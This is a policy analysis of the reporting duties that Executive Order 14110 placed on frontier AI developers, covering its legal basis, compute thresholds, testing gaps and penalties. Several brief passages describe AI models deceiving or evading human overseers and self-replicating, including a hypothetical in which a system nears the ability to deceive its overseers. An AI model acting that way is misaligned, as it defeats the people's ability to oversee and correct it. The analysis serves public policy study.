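# Was Executive Order 14110 too weak to constrain frontier AI developers?

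## What the order required of frontier AI developers

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Its 36 pages covered subjects including immigration, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies. Nearly all of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. One short part, section 4.2, required frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time, to report to the government. The dispute over whether the order was too weak is mostly about that section.

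### Where the power came from

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, addressed primarily to the departments under him. The Constitution does not mention such orders. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. So in practice, a President who wants to bind a private AI company has to find an existing statute that lets him do it. Richards also notes that a later President can generally revoke any executive order.

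Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industry and national defense. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and demand reports and records from any person, as needed to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that AI models fall under this heading because makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. It said the government therefore needs to know which large models exist, how reliable they are and how well their owners protect them. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of company that would have to report.

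### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data, without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and work across a wide range of contexts. The definition includes only models that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

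The definition gives three examples of such performance:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
- permitting a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

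A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse questions about nerve agents still counted if someone could extract knowledge about them from it.

This definition depends on how dangerous a model is, which is hard to judge, particularly before the model has been trained. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told TIME (*Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, 2023) that experts did not know how to draw the line. The order therefore included a stopgap based on the amount of computation, described below.

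### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. A developer could therefore have to give the government information before it had trained anything. The reporting duty was ongoing.

Companies had to report three kinds of information about their models. The first was any ongoing or planned activity to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model, along with the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process. The second was who owned and possessed the model's weights (its learned parameters) and what the developer was doing to prevent their theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

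Finally, companies had to report the results of red-team testing, structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws in a model, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

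(In 2024, when the Commerce Department restated these requirements in a draft regulation, its list had a fourth item: other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. Section 4.2 has no such item.)

The order also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This requirement applied even to owners that were not AI developers, such as a firm that built a large data center to rent out.

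### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and to update the definition regularly, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set interim thresholds that applied until the Secretary issued a definition.

The order set the reporting threshold for models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold was $10^{26}$ operations for most models and $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower, for those trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins.

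A cluster had to be reported if it met three conditions together: its machines sat in a single data center, network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, and its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was $10^{20}$ operations per second. The model and cluster figures fit together roughly as follows. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would need

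$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the general threshold. (Real training runs get only part of the theoretical speed, so the actual time would be longer.) The same cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes.

### The duty on cloud providers

Developers can rent computing clusters instead of owning them. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) dealt with foreign customers who train models on rented American machines. Here Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations that would require reports, rather than to require them directly, as he had for the duties above. He also relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

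Under the planned regulations, a US cloud provider would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used its services to train a large AI model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would have to at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Until the department set other criteria, a model qualified if training it took more than $10^{26}$ operations and used a cluster of the size described above. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to give the same information to the American provider. They would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from.

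### The agencies

Four bodies matter for the rest of the story, all of them in the Commerce Department or the department itself.

Section 4.2 assigned its powers to the Secretary of Commerce. An earlier executive order had delegated the relevant Defense Production Act authority from the President to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, better known for administering export controls, ran the reporting scheme and received the companies' answers.

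The order assigned the technical work to NIST, which writes standards but does not enforce them. Section 4.1 gave it 270 days to produce guidelines for red-team testing, especially of dual-use foundation models, and to start work on benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities.

In the week of the order's signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to develop testing standards and evaluate the most advanced models. Section 4.2 gives the institute no role of its own and no power to demand anything from a developer. The institute outlasted the order, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would stay within NIST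 and test companies' models under voluntary agreements.

### From signature to revocation

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed the order. The Federal Register published it two days later.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The 90-day deadline for the reporting duty fell on 28 January.
- 29 January 2024: The administration announced, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that agencies had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024), notes that the same statement covered a draft rule for cloud companies.
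- 26 July 2024: NIST reached its deadline for the testing guidelines.
- 11 September 2024: BIS published a proposed rule that would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and plans for the following six months. Comments were due by 11 October. BIS never issued a final version.
- Late October 2024: In a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, the White House listed the reports from developers among its most significant accomplishments on AI.
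- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. It is item (ggg) in a list of 78 revoked actions in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).
- 31 January 2025: A further Trump order appeared in the Federal Register (2025). It told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance".

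### The charge of weakness

Critics began calling the order too weak within days of its signing. Commentators tend to run their complaints together, but these include at least five separate claims, and the evidence may be good for some and poor for others.

1. *No pre-approval.* A developer had to tell the government about a model but did not need its permission to train or release one. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* pointed out that the order contained no licensing regime for the most advanced models, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had embraced the idea.

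2. *Weak penalties.* Section 4.2 sets no fine or other sanction of its own, so any penalty for silence had to come from the DPA. In the DC Journal, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the lack of enforcement "a dangerous mistake", and Axios thought the order depended largely on the goodwill of tech companies.

3. *No power to halt training.* Suppose a company reported that its new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told TIME that it was "totally unclear" what would happen next. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Secretary of Commerce, had said that the reports would allow her department to judge whether companies' precautions were enough, but section 4.2 contains no procedure for acting on that judgment. Not everyone read the silence in the same way: Samuel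 Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to step in and block the model or even order its deletion.

4. *Too few models covered.* When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached $10^{26}$ operations. TIME cited an estimate by the research organization Epoch that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of that. An administration official told a briefing that this was deliberate, and that the next generation of leading models would probably cross the line.

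5. *Too little capacity.* Reports are of little use if nobody in government has the time or skill to read them. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* described the agencies that had to carry out such plans as understaffed, and the American Security Project's *Biden’s AI Safety Plan* argued that most of the order's initiatives needed money and support from Congress. The order itself brought no money. Its closing provisions make everything "subject to the availability of appropriations", which is standard wording (Trump's orders carry it too) but a real constraint for a new scheme.

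A speaker at a U.S. House hearing made the opposite criticism, calling the reporting duty an overreach that stretched emergency powers to cover something Congress had never authorized.

Defenders of the order have two main replies to the charge that it was weak. They argue first that the law allowed little more. Toner herself attributed the uncertainty about enforcement to the limits of executive power and said it was up to Congress to act next. They also argue that reporting was a first stage, because a government cannot easily decide what to forbid until it knows what the companies are building and what their models can do.

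## What the text of the order left developers free to do

On both of those replies, the order itself required little beyond reports. Following a single model through section 4.2, from plan to release, shows how little the developer had to do at each stage.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose that in early 2024 an American company plans to train a general-purpose chatbot with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, three times the reporting threshold. After training, its testers find that the model gives amateurs real help with making a biological weapon. The company reports this to the government but still wants to release the model.

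The last part is fairly plausible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario with a similar dispute, in which a company's tests reveal that a model has dangerous biological abilities and its engineers add safeguards. Some of the company's scientists doubt that the safeguards will hold, but the executives side with the less worried ones and release the model. Courtney Radsch, in Brookings' collection of short comments *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, pointed out that big technology firms had already released products that their own teams called unsafe.

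Before the run starts, the company is "demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. It therefore has to tell the Commerce Department about the planned training and the physical and cyber protections around it. (There is a wrinkle here. The interim threshold applies to a model that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and nobody has trained this one yet. But BIS sent its January 2024 survey to companies with plans as well as to those already developing models, so it evidently did not read the wording that strictly.)

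The order sets no waiting period, so the company can start training the same day it files its report. Section 4.2 also does not require it to predict what the model will be able to do, or to explain how it would shut the model down in an emergency. Wasil and colleagues list both as requirements a later government might add. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), thought that the developer of an obviously safe model could more or less satisfy the reporting duty in one sentence, by giving the amount of computation, the data center and the name of a standard set of tests. He was answering people who feared a heavy burden, but his example also suggests how little a report could contain.

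### Tests that nobody had to run

Until NIST finished its guidance, a company had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four subjects listed earlier. A company that had conducted none had no test results to report. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy called this odd in the DC Journal, and Wasil and colleagues also read the order as requiring no safety testing of any kind.

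Whether the order required testing is a little less clear for the period after NIST's guidance. From then on, companies had to report each developed model's "performance in relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". No provision of section 4.2 tells developers to run the tests, and the stated purpose of the guidance in section 4.1 is "to enable developers" to conduct them. Someone could still argue that the reporting requirement assumes a test for every finished model, and a determined Commerce Department might have insisted on one. That reading seems like a stretch, though probably not an impossible one.

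Several advocacy groups thought the order required more of developers than it did. On the day of the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2023) welcomed "affirmative testing requirements", citing a White House fact sheet. Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023) praises "premarket testing requirements". In *Biden’s New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, Robert Weissman, the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, was pleased to see "affirmative duties on companies to test the safety of their products", but said his organization still had to review the details.

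Section 4.2 contains no such duty. The nearest thing in the Federal Register text is a policy statement in section 2, which calls for mechanisms to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". That statement guides federal agencies, which have to follow it only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". At least one commentator had a change of mind because the text differed from the summary. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* has an update saying that its writer, after reading the whole order, was "far less positive" about its impact.

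An optional test combined with a compulsory report also creates an awkward incentive. A company that looked hard for dangerous abilities might end up with something alarming to send to Washington, while one that did not look could send a clean report. Gary Marcus, a prominent commentator on AI, predicted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that companies would poke for loopholes "and surely find them". To avoid reporting a bad test result, a company did not even need a loophole. (Companies have other reasons to test, such as their reputation and their own safety policies, so it does not follow that many of them would have stopped.)

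If the company does test, it might ask two groups of people without biological training to plan the production of a pathogen, one using the model and the other using only a search engine. If the group with the model does far better, the company must report the result, because it falls within the first of the four interim subjects, which is lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.

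The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but of these, the interim list of test subjects includes only biological weapons. A result about nerve agents therefore had no item of its own on the list, at least until NIST's guidance arrived.

How a company discovered a problem also mattered. Wasil and colleagues read the order as not requiring a developer to alert the government if it noticed a worrying ability halfway through development, without a formal safety test. The order's definition of red-teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", supports their reading, because an engineer who notices a problem while chatting with a half-trained model is not conducting a structured test. The extra item in BIS's 2024 draft regulation, on other safety and national security information, might have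 narrowed this gap, but the draft never took effect.

### From the report to the release

The order required companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis" but set no deadline for reporting an alarming test result, either in days or relative to the model's release. Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* says companies had to share information before releasing a model. The administration probably expected this, since the reporting duty began with training plans, but section 4.2 does not tie test results to the release date. Under the order alone, a company could release its chatbot first and include the results of weapons-related tests in its next report. The Commerce Department could have set a tighter deadline in its own survey or regulation, because the order left the schedule to it.

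Section 8 of the order required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up a program, working with organizations that take part voluntarily, that included a central repository for tracking harm that AI causes in healthcare. Section 4 had no equivalent for frontier developers.

Nobody outside the company had to check the report either. The company could choose the testers, design the test and write up the results itself. Under section 4.1, the Department of Energy had to develop tools for finding nuclear, chemical and biological hazards in AI models, but the order gave it no right to use them on a private company's model. The department was to "consult" the AI laboratories. The AI Safety Institute was building testing teams, but Wasil and colleagues note that companies gave it access to their models at their own discretion.

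In its October 2024 comment on the draft regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risks, focused on this weakness. It welcomed the draft but asked BIS to create a registry of large collections of AI chips and to plan for increasingly direct verification, including security mechanisms on the chips that confirm their location and use. BIS could then have cross-checked what companies told it. But the registry would mostly have helped BIS catch unreported training runs. BIS could not have used it to judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good, because that takes access to the model and people who know some biology.

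Section 4.2 directs the information to "the Federal Government" and does not require anyone to publish it, so university scientists, rival developers and customers would not necessarily have learned what a company had found. There is a decent argument for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen is itself dangerous. But the order did not require a public summary or redacted version, or even a public list of the models that companies had reported.

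The company then decides what to do about its model. Along with the test results, it must describe "any associated measures" it has taken to meet "safety objectives", which the order does not define. Suppose the company trains the model to refuse questions about pathogens, repeats the test and finds that the refusals stop 80% of the dangerous answers. It reports that figure, but the order does not set a percentage that would be enough. Green-Lowe objected in the DC Journal that there were no minimum standards for safety measures and that each developer could decide whether its own were adequate.

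A finding that a model substantially lowers the barrier to biological weapons for non-experts has one legal effect. The order's definition gives such a model as an example of a dual-use foundation model. The finding therefore removes any doubt that the reporting requirements apply, and the company must keep reporting.

Section 4.2 does not require a company to ask permission, give notice or wait for an answer before it releases a model. Henshall (2023) reported in TIME Helen Toner's remark that it was "totally unclear" what would happen after a failed test. Her remark describes the text accurately, and the text does not even set a pass mark.

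### The Commerce Secretary's answer

Raimondo, who evidently saw the reports as more than paperwork, gave the administration's reply the day after the signing. Besides saying that her department would judge companies' precautions, she told CNBC that "we plan to hold these companies accountable", as Henshall reported.

The timing of the reporting duty partly supports her. The duty began when a company planned to train a model, so the government would have known about the example model before it existed. Even at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the reporting limit would need about 35 days to train it, three times as long as for a model at the threshold. A larger cluster would be faster, but companies usually then spend time on tuning and testing. Officials who took the first report seriously would have had a chance to ask questions, offer help with testing or object before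 the release. A rule that began at the release would have given them much less time.

Toner described the thinking behind the duty in similar terms. Developers were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, which she called "kind of crazy", and the government was replying, "you have to tell us more". She did not say whether that reply was enough, but she expected that Congress would have to reinforce it.

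Still, Raimondo's answer depends on steps that are not in the order. The Secretary could judge a company's precautions, but only by a standard she set herself. She could then ask for better precautions, but the company could decline. A later section considers whether another law would have let her require them.

### Risks that got a study or a description

The chatbot in the example is the easy case because its developer tested it and kept control of it. The order did even less to address several other dangers.

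*Openly released weights.* The example company could post its model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. Safeguards are then of limited use because users can remove them, a risk stated explicitly in section 4.6. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards within a few months, when nobody can recall the model. The order's response was to give the Commerce Department 270 days to hold a public consultation and send the President a report with recommendations. Developers remained free to publish weights during that time and afterward.

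*What the executive order means for openness in AI*, a post in the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, argues that serious legal liability would amount to a ban on releasing model weights, and calls it fortunate that the order contains neither liability nor licensing. The order's critics and these defenders agree about what it left out, but disagree about whether open release is a danger that needs a rule or a public good that a rule would destroy.

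The order addressed loss of human control in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which mentions deceiving human overseers, and in its interim list of topics for testing, which includes self-replication but not deception. A developer that found either ability in a model had no duty to contain the model, stop training it or keep a reliable way of switching it off.

Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that uses an AI system to speed up its own research tenfold. Tests show that the system is close to being able to deceive its overseers. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. Wasil and colleagues think the government should halt further development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours of spotting such warning signs. They present the scenario as plausible rather than likely.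 If something like it had happened in 2024, section 4.2 would have required the company to report its test results, but the rules would have allowed its leaders to continue development.

When a company uses a model internally, harm can begin before any release. The order covered this case better than a rule about products would have, because a company had to report a large model even if it never sold it. But the company did not have to report how it used the model internally or accept any limit on that use. A lawyer might argue, though, that using one model to build the next is reportable as an activity "related to training, developing, or producing" a dual-use foundation model. The phrase is broad enough to support that reading, but the order does not settle the point.

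Developers had to describe the physical and cyber measures that protected their model weights from theft, but they did not have to meet any security standard. A company that reported keeping its weights on an ordinary server with a password would have complied. Section 4.1 directed NIST to write guidance on secure software development for these models, but section 4.2 did not require anyone to follow it. The order did not expressly require companies to tell the government about a theft, but they did have to report on the "possession" of their weights, and officials could reasonably have read that to include possession by a thief.

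Wasil and colleagues want much more, such as a requirement to keep the weights of the most capable models in a data center cut off from outside networks, because the government has few options left once a foreign state holds a copy. John Villasenor, another contributor to the Brookings collection, worried that the reports would make theft more likely, since a government database of who holds which weights and how they protect them would serve as a target list for foreign hackers. His objection is about how well the government would guard the data, but it also counts against the idea that more reporting always means more security.

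*Rented computing power.* Green-Lowe complained in the DC Journal that the order would require reports on foreign use of American cloud services but could not block it. His example was Falcon 180B, a large language model from the United Arab Emirates trained on computers rented from Amazon. He was nearly right, since the only conduct that Section 4.2 would have forbidden outright was a failure to report. Under the planned regulations, American cloud companies would have had to stop a foreign reseller from offering their services if it did not file reports.

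*Whistleblowing.* A company's own staff are the people most likely to notice that it is hiding or ignoring a danger. Section 4 neither protects employees who warn the government nor sets up an office to receive their warnings. In 2024, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a statement called Right to Warn, which Wasil and colleagues quote. They said that companies had "only weak obligations" to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts.

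Suppose an employee of the example company thinks the release is reckless. The release is lawful under the order, so she has no violation to report. She would be in a stronger position if the company hid the test results from the Commerce Department, because that would breach the reporting duty, though a particular whistleblower law might not cover her. Wasil and colleagues suggest a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with researchers at the three to five leading developers, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as inspectors do at nuclear plants.

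### Who objected, and to what

Most of the published criticism dates from the first days after the signing, and much of it concerns other parts of the order, so the number of critics is limited evidence that the order was too weak to constrain frontier developers.

Writing in the Brookings collection, Mark MacCarthy called the order's new requirements on companies, apart from the reporting duty, "pretty slim pickings". He mentioned an official's warning that the administration would go to court to enforce that duty if necessary. His main complaint was that other parts of the order directed agencies to write voluntary standards, and that the administration did not say which new powers it needed from Congress.

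Two law professors who spoke to Scientific American also looked beyond section 4.2. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University wanted more enforcement requirements for finding and reducing bias in AI systems. Daniel Ho of Stanford called the order a "very important advance" but stressed that Congress would have to legislate. He also doubted that agencies would carry out their instructions, because he had found that less than half of the actions in earlier AI orders had verifiably been carried out. A third, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, was more hopeful. He expected standards for the government's own AI to spread to the private sector because the government is such a large customer. That could plausibly improve products that agencies buy, but it seems a weak way to influence how a company trains its next model.

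Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the order "only a first step" and said White House measures were no substitute for regulation and legislation. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted "strong enforcement as companies attempt to set a self-regulatory tone", according to the institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*. She also praised the order's attention to labor, civil rights and privacy, but did not single out the reporting duty.

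Green-Lowe's article is the most detailed criticism of the reporting duty itself, and most of its criticisms are consistent with the order's text. The one exception is his complaint that the order only told agencies to "consider initiating a rulemaking", a phrase that comes from its immigration provisions. Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports, and she had 90 days to impose that requirement.

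His best point is a contrast with section 4.4 of the same order, which sought to stop people from buying dangerous DNA. That section called for a framework for screening purchases and told agencies that fund life-science research to make compliance a condition of their grants. A laboratory that bought DNA from a supplier outside the framework risked losing federal funding. This would have made it harder for someone who had got weapon advice from the example chatbot to obtain the materials. But the requirement worked through grants, which biology laboratories depend on, and the order attached no similar condition to anything frontier developers needed from the government.

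*Reactions to the Executive Order* describes the mood among people worried about catastrophic risks from AI as "cautious optimism", even though Mowshowitz himself considered the order almost entirely a set of requests for government reports and noticed that it left out licensing and liability. Anton Korinek, an economist who had earlier called for regulation of frontier AI, wrote in the Brookings collection that he would "sleep a little better tonight". Many in this group seem to have compared the order with the previous situation, in which the government had only voluntary promises from the companies, rather than with a licensing regime.

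Some opponents of regulation also doubted that the reports would achieve much. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Fox News (Lee, 2024) that the "loosely defined reporting requirements" would lead to selective and inconsistent enforcement, and would burden companies without making them meaningfully more accountable. He wanted the government to look at how people use AI rather than at the size of models. But like Green-Lowe, he objected to the order's vagueness. Neither a company nor an official could tell from the order what counted as an adequate answer.

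### What officials might have done with a bad report

Section 4.2 required only reports, but it did not prevent officials from doing more. Section 13, in the Federal Register text, states that nothing in the order shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that law already gives to a department, so the government kept its powers under other statutes. Samuel Hammond, the economist who expected the government to block a dangerous model, was relying on those powers, not on section 4.2.

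There are a few hints that the administration meant to go further. Section 4.4 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models. In its draft regulation of September 2024, BIS emphasized that the government must be ready to act to ensure that companies train these models appropriately and that the models are safe and reliable, according to Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024). It is hard to know how much weight to give this language, since agencies often use such terms to explain why they need information.

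Wasil and colleagues describe how a warning could go unheeded if the junior official who receives it does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who lacks the background to see why it matters. They found no formal plans for such a case and recommended drawing some up, with agreed triggers for action and regular drills.

The example company's report might have led the Secretary of Commerce to call its chief executive. A chief executive who wanted the government as a customer, or feared a new law, might well then have postponed the release. But BIS might also have left the report unread. The order permitted either outcome, and which was more likely depended on the people in office, their legal advice and how many staff they had to read the reports.

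## The penalties for not reporting

The order's reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which has its own penalties, including prison, though critics often describe the requirement as toothless. According to *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a White House spokesperson told reporters that the mandate "will be enforceable".

### What the law punishes

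Section 705(c) makes it a crime to "willfully" fail to do what the section, or a rule or order under it, requires. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000, and prices have more than doubled since.

"Willfully" means, roughly, that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A company that failed to report because it honestly underestimated its training compute would not have committed this crime. The same is probably true of a company that read a vague phrase in its own favor, for example by deciding that an internal experiment was not "relevant" red-team testing. Prosecutors would have had the easiest case against a company that received the government's questions, understood them and refused to answer.

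Under the regulations in force at the time, nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) also pointed out. A company that BIS had overlooked therefore probably broke no law by not reporting. The draft regulation of September 2024 would have closed this gap by requiring companies to notify BIS without being asked.

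If a company ignored a survey, BIS could have started with a subpoena, a slower route than prosecution that it describes in its rule on industry surveys in the Federal Register (2015). If the company still refuses, the government asks a federal district court to order compliance. Defying that order is contempt of court. Section 705 doesn't cap the punishment for contempt, and judges can impose daily fines until the company obeys. Those fines could be a much bigger threat to a rich company than $10,000.

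Section 706 of the act (50 U.S.C. 4556) also lets the government ask a court for an injunction against anyone who has violated the act or is about to, and the court can issue a temporary order while the case continues. The speed of a temporary order could have mattered, because a dispute over a subpoena could easily outlast the 35 or so days of training in the earlier example.

(Section 706 also preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before a rule or order under the act ended. Trump's revocation of the order therefore arguably did not erase liability for a refusal in 2024, though it is hard to imagine his administration bringing the case.)

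A dishonest report falls under a different law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, the false statements statute. It is a felony to knowingly and willfully tell a federal agency something false that matters to its work, or to hide such a fact through a trick or scheme. The usual maximum is five years in prison. BIS surveys typically end with a company official certifying that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, according to the bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys*. An executive who certified invented test results would have risked five times as long in prison as one who refused to answer. The heavier penalty makes some sense, because BIS might never notice a false answer, while a missing one would be obvious.

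Evasive answers were also risky, because the same regulations treat a response as noncompliant if it gives only totals where BIS asked for specifics. A private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse an omission. The regulations allow BIS to exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year, but do not require it to. That exception is odd for frontier AI, where a new company with enough money can quickly rent a large cluster.

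These penalties all apply to withholding information or lying, not to releasing a model. Suppose the company with the biological weapons result reports it accurately, answers every follow-up question and releases the model anyway. It has not violated Section 705 or made a false statement, and a court could not stop the release under Section 706, because the release does not violate the act.

### How large the fine could be

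Most descriptions give the penalty as $10,000, including the summaries of the draft regulation by Mayer Brown (2024) and Winston & Strawn. BIS's own rules give the same figure, but it probably understates the penalty for a company.

The general federal fines statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets default maximum fines for all federal crimes. A crime with a maximum sentence of one year is a Class A misdemeanor, for which the U.S. Code's *Sentence of fine* (2011) allows fines of up to $200,000 for an organization and $100,000 for an individual, if no one died as a result. These amounts replace a lower figure in the specific law unless that law expressly exempts the offense from section 3571. Section 705(c) contains no such exemption, so the maximum fine for a company that willfully refused to report was most likely $200,000, twenty times the usual figure. For a felony such as a false statement, the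 maximum was $500,000.

The statute alternatively allows a fine of up to twice the gain that someone made from the offense, which could in theory be much higher. But it is unclear what a company gains by not reporting. The model's revenue does not obviously count, because the company could lawfully have trained and sold the model after reporting it. In a manual, the U.S. Department of Justice also reminds prosecutors who use this alternative of *Apprendi v. New Jersey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, the facts that raise a maximum sentence. Prosecutors would have had to prove the size of the gain to that standard.

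### Would a fine have deterred anyone?

A simple way to estimate the deterrent effect is to multiply the fine by the chance of conviction:

$$\text{expected fine} = p \times F$$

where $p$ is the probability that a court convicts the company and $F$ is the fine. The table compares the maximum fines with a training run costing $100 million, and uses a 10% chance of conviction purely as an illustration.

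| Offense and source of the maximum | Maximum fine for a company | Share of a $100 million run | Expected fine at $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to report, Section 705(c) alone | $10,000 | 0.01% | $1,000 |
| Refusing to report, with section 3571 | $200,000 | 0.2% | $20,000 |
| False report, with section 3571 | $500,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 |

The true chance of conviction for an open refusal might be far above 10%, because the evidence would be a survey with no answer. But even certain conviction would cost the company a tiny fraction of what it spent on training. (Later state and EU laws on AI allow much larger fines.)

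The fine should arguably be compared with the burden of reporting, though, not with the $100 million cost of training, because a company that reported could still train its model. Reporting required it to give up only some secrecy and staff time, and against that burden the penalty looks modest rather than absurd. In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that its draft regulation would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or about $67,000 in staff time at an assumed $200 an hour. A $10,000 fine would not outweigh this even if conviction were certain, but a $200,000 fine would if the company saw more than a one-in-three chance of conviction.

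The fines are less effective if a company fears what officials will do with its report. Suppose its managers expect that a bad test result would lead the government to press for a three-month delay, and that the delay would cost $50 million. Then no fine in the table is nearly large enough to make them report. The fines were probably large enough to encourage routine paperwork, but far too small to make a company disclose a result it badly wanted to hide.

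### Prison and government contracts

Section 705(c) applies to "any person", which includes individuals, so prosecutors could have charged an executive who ordered a company's refusal to report. The company could treat a fine as a business expense, but the executive could face prison. A small chance of a criminal conviction may well have worried that executive more than a fine the company was certain to receive. However, people convicted of a first misdemeanor often avoid prison, and in a large company it can be hard to prove who made the decision.

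Losing the government as a customer could have cost more than any of the fines. Federal procurement rules let agencies bar contractors from new contracts after certain convictions, including for false statements. BIS wrote in its draft regulation that the reports would help the government decide which models the defense industry could use. A company that refused to describe its security would have given military buyers a reason to choose a competitor, without any court involvement. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* makes a similar point about a 2026 order that has no penalties for developers who opt out. The law firm thinks "voluntary" participation may still matter because the government buys so much.

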